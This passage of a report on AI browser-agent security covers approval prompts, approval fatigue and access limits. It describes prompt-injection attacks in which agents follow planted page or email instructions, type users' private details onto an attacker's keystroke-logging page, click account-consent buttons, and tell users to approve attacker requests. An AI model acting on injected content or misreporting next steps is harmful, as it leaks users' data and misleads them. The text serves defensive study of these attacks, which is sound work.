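That safeguard works only if typing alone has no serious effect, but many online documents save and share each keystroke. If an attacker could read a shared document on the same site as the user's private files, a deceived agent could leak a file by typing its contents there, with no further click for SPIDES to check. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that their reader labels can miss leaks within one site.

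SPIDES also works only with agents that read a text outline of the page. An agent that reads screenshots would need a way to cover the untrusted parts of the screenshot. UCM does this by replacing those parts before the page appears.

### A user who never makes a mistake

The 0% attack success rate depends on the user as well as the software. SPIDES asks the user for approval when an action fails its policies, and the MicroNet tests assumed an ideal user who approved every legitimate request and refused every request that the attacker had influenced. When a false-data attack led to a request for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as this user and was told which text the attacker controlled, which a real user wouldn't know.

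SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Most of the extra requests result from its wider protection. When Zverev and colleagues added approvals to the other defences so that all gave the same guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with up to eight approvals allowed.

The number of approval requests could grow in a long session because the context's label never becomes less restrictive. After reading one review, even a harmless one, an agent needs approval for every later click on a trusted site. To decide correctly, the user would have to work out whether the review influenced the click.

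## Asking the user, and limiting what the agent can reach

SPIDES leaves its hardest cases to the user, and the main AI browsers do the same to some degree. A browser can ask the user to confirm a risky step, but this helps only if the user notices what is wrong. It can also withhold access that a theft requires, such as the user's logins. Withholding access still works when an attacker has deceived both the model and the user, but it also prevents some tasks people want done.

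### When current browsers ask

In December 2025, Google described its rules for Gemini in Chrome in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Under these rules, a fixed list determines which sites need the user's approval, while other checks, some using models, try to recognise consequential actions such as payments. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the rules for its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. Anthropic divides its rules between *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

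| Product | Sites that need approval | Actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Banking, medical and other sites on a fixed list | Signing in with a saved password, buying, paying, sending messages |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Every new site, by default | Bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to reverse |
| Claude in Chrome | Financial sites | Granting authorisations, changing permission settings, entering sensitive information |

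Atlas used supervision as well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* explains that, from the browser's launch in October 2025, its agent paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI moved many of Atlas's functions to a Chrome extension, which it updated on 15 October 2026. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that users can allow a site once, allow it permanently or allow all sites. Some organisations can also set site rules that their staff can't override, but those rules don't apply when ChatGPT controls the browser through Computer Use, a separate feature.

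Claude in Chrome has three modes. The user can approve each action, let an automatic safety check review them, or skip both. The automatic check is the default in the newer version of the side panel. Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Claude did follow instructions from an email in Zenity Labs' attack, so at least part of the list describes how the model should behave rather than what the software prevents.

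### What Operator's confirmations caught and missed

In 2025, Johann Rehberger tested the confirmations in ChatGPT Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own browser. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes three kinds of check. On some pages, Operator told the user to monitor the agent's typing and clicks. It sometimes asked in the chat whether to proceed with an action. When a task crossed from one website to another, it might pause and show a separate dialogue.

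These checks usually stopped the agent before the click that would complete a change. In one test, Operator followed injected instructions to change the user's GitHub status. It opened the right page and typed the attacker's words, but asked the user before pressing the button. On Rehberger's first attempt, Operator had changed the status without asking, though he couldn't reproduce this.

Operator hardly ever asked the user before typing text. Rehberger therefore built a page that sent text to his server as Operator typed it, without a button press. Instructions on GitHub led Operator to a settings page where the user was logged in, then to Rehberger's page, where it typed the user's private details. He obtained a private email address from a demonstration account on Hacker News, and an address and phone number from Booking.com.

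Most of the separate dialogues warned only that websites might contain conflicting instructions, so a user couldn't tell which text was suspect. Rehberger did not report success rates, and his demonstrations stopped working about two weeks after he sent them to OpenAI. The demonstrations still show why a browser has to treat typing as a way of sending data, as SPIDES does. Anthropic's rule about entering sensitive information also covers typing, but only if the software recognises the information as sensitive.

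### An agent that presses the approval button

Websites also ask for confirmation when an outside application requests access to someone's account. They show a consent screen where the account holder must click to approve. Hossen found that an agent can be led to click the approval button in the account holder's place.

All 73 undefended runs ended as the attacker wanted. Of these, 53 were approvals of this kind and 20 were registrations of an outside address for billing events. In June 2026, Hossen ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in browser-use, an open-source framework, on a test server that treated each agent's browser as the user's logged-in session. The attacker could write a two-sentence note on a page the agent had to read, but could not change the user's task or the service.

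The consent screen didn't help. In all 53 approvals, it displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of them, it also asked the reader to review the details before approving.

A browser could require the user's own approval outside the web page, as Anthropic's rule on granting authorisations does. The browser would still have to recognise what the button did, which might be harder on Hossen's page because it called the request an "access review" and avoided the standard terms.

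### Comparing the request with the task

Hossen's solution puts the check in the service that grants access. Before the agent starts, the service receives an "authority envelope", a list of what the user's task authorises. For an outside application, the list names the application and the account. For billing events, it gives the exact address that should receive them.

When a request arrives, the service compares these details with the list and rejects any request that doesn't match. A task that asks only for a summary has an empty list, so the service rejects every request for access. The attacker's text can change what the agent requests but not the list, which is complete before the agent reads any page.

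The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs protected by the check, sometimes more than once, but the service rejected all 103 requests. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user's task had named the action.

Hossen then tested a case in which the user named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's request in all five runs, and the service rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no request in any of its eight runs.

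Blocking the request didn't stop the attacker from influencing the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 protected runs with a consent screen, the agent told the user that approving the access review was a next step. A user who followed this advice would give the attacker the access that the service had just refused. Hossen therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly.

These perfect scores depend on a correct list. Hossen's software could extract one only from task sentences that followed one of two patterns, and returned an empty list for any other. A real service would have to interpret ordinary requests, recognise that an agent was in control, and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. The test also checked the scope of access only against what the service had displayed, so a real list would need to state how much access the user intended.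 An attacker could still direct the agent to an unprotected form that has the same effect.

The check makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use. If the user asks the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks" in a guide, the service rejects the address in that guide even when the address is legitimate. The user then has to repeat the request with the address included.

### How people answer repeated prompts

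People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic consider it a core vulnerability.

The largest study, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), concerns a coding agent, not a browser. Users approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

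The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the study to support its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

SPIDES asks for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so a user would reach 50 prompts after about 27 tasks. If one task in 10,000 involved an attack, the user would answer about 18,400 prompts for every attack. Nobody has measured how people respond to SPIDES's prompts over that many tasks. If users refused dangerous requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 86% of the attacks that reached a prompt would succeed.

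Better approval prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices. The file name and recipient looked normal, so a prompt that showed only the final step would hide the problem.

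| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

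The benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They made only 12 decisions each, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone using a browser every day.

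The facts in an approval prompt must also come from a reliable source. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that approval provides no security if an attacker can influence the description of the action. In Hossain and colleagues' design, software records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's account.

Developers can also reduce the number of approval prompts, for example by running the agent in a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Without such measures, some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

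Anthropic's automatic check avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it is a classifier and can miss attacks. In attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves.

### Giving the agent fewer accounts

Limiting the agent's access can protect users even when they aren't paying attention. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent didn't use the user's existing cookies and couldn't access their accounts without specific approval. The five Comet exploits would have failed in such a mode, because Gmail would have shown the agent a login page instead of the user's messages.

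OpenAI's cloud browser also starts without the user's logins. In August 2026, OpenAI added a form that lets people sign in without showing their password to the model, as Voorhees (2026) describes in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The model can still use the account, though, and the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Someone who signs in to their email for one task may leave it open to an attack during the next.

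Anthropic suggests using Claude in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This also limits what the agent can reach, but only as long as the user keeps those accounts out of the profile.

### Chrome's limits on origins

Chrome's design limits which sites an agent may use for each task. Parker describes two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones.

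Suppose the user asks the agent to add the ingredients of an online recipe to a grocery basket. The recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. If a comment on the recipe contained an instruction to fetch the user's email, the agent would have to request Gmail as a new origin. A separate model, which has not read the web pages, would check whether Gmail was relevant to the task and should refuse the request. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome also restricts it to known public addresses, much as OpenAI's Safe Url does.

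The browser enforces the sets, but a model still selects the sites in them. If the task involves email, Gmail has to be available, and an attacker's message may be in the inbox. Data can also move from any readable site to any writable one, so the sets reduce the possible leaks but don't eliminate them.

By December 2025, Google had implemented only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could still read frames from other sites. The full design would hide those frames if they were irrelevant. Parker's post gives no attack success rates.

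Google engineers have since proposed a more general permission system. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), the system would extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets software control a browser. A user could let an agent search a shop for products but block it from opening an outside payment site. The system can't yet distinguish one button from another, so an agent with permission to click on a site could still press "delete". In November 2026 it was only a prototype, and Google had not decided whether to add it to Chrome.

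### What the limits cost

Each restriction removes some useful tasks along with the attacks.

| Restriction | What it protects | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Data and actions behind the user's logins | Tasks in email, shopping and other accounts |
| Separate browser or profile | Accounts the user hasn't signed in to there | Existing logins and saved data |
| List of permitted sites | Every site that isn't on the list | Open-ended research |
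| Chrome's origin limits | Sites that seem irrelevant to the task | Tasks that need a site the check wrongly refuses |
| Ban on an action, such as buying | Whatever that action could harm | The final step of tasks that require it |

One reply is that many tasks don't need a general agent. Comparing public prices or summarising an article requires no login, and other tasks need only one site. In MicroNet, 34 of the 56 legitimate tasks required no movement of data between sites. Zverev and colleagues wrote those tasks for a test, so the proportion is weak evidence of what people ask for in practice. But it shows that a narrow agent can handle a variety of work.

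OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* already recommends something similar. It advises people to use the built-in browser, which keeps its own cookies and logins, for public pages, and the Chrome extension for tasks that need their existing sign-ins. Users have to choose correctly each time, and the extension is more convenient for anyone already logged in.

An agent with limited access can still cause harm. One confined to the user's email reads messages from strangers and may be able to send replies. If it only has to summarise the inbox, the developer can stop it from sending mail and loading outside images. A forged command could still distort the summary, but an attacker would have fewer ways to get the messages out. Access is harder to limit when the user wants to rebook a flight, because the agent may have to read the airline's email, check the user's calendar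 and change a booking in the same task.
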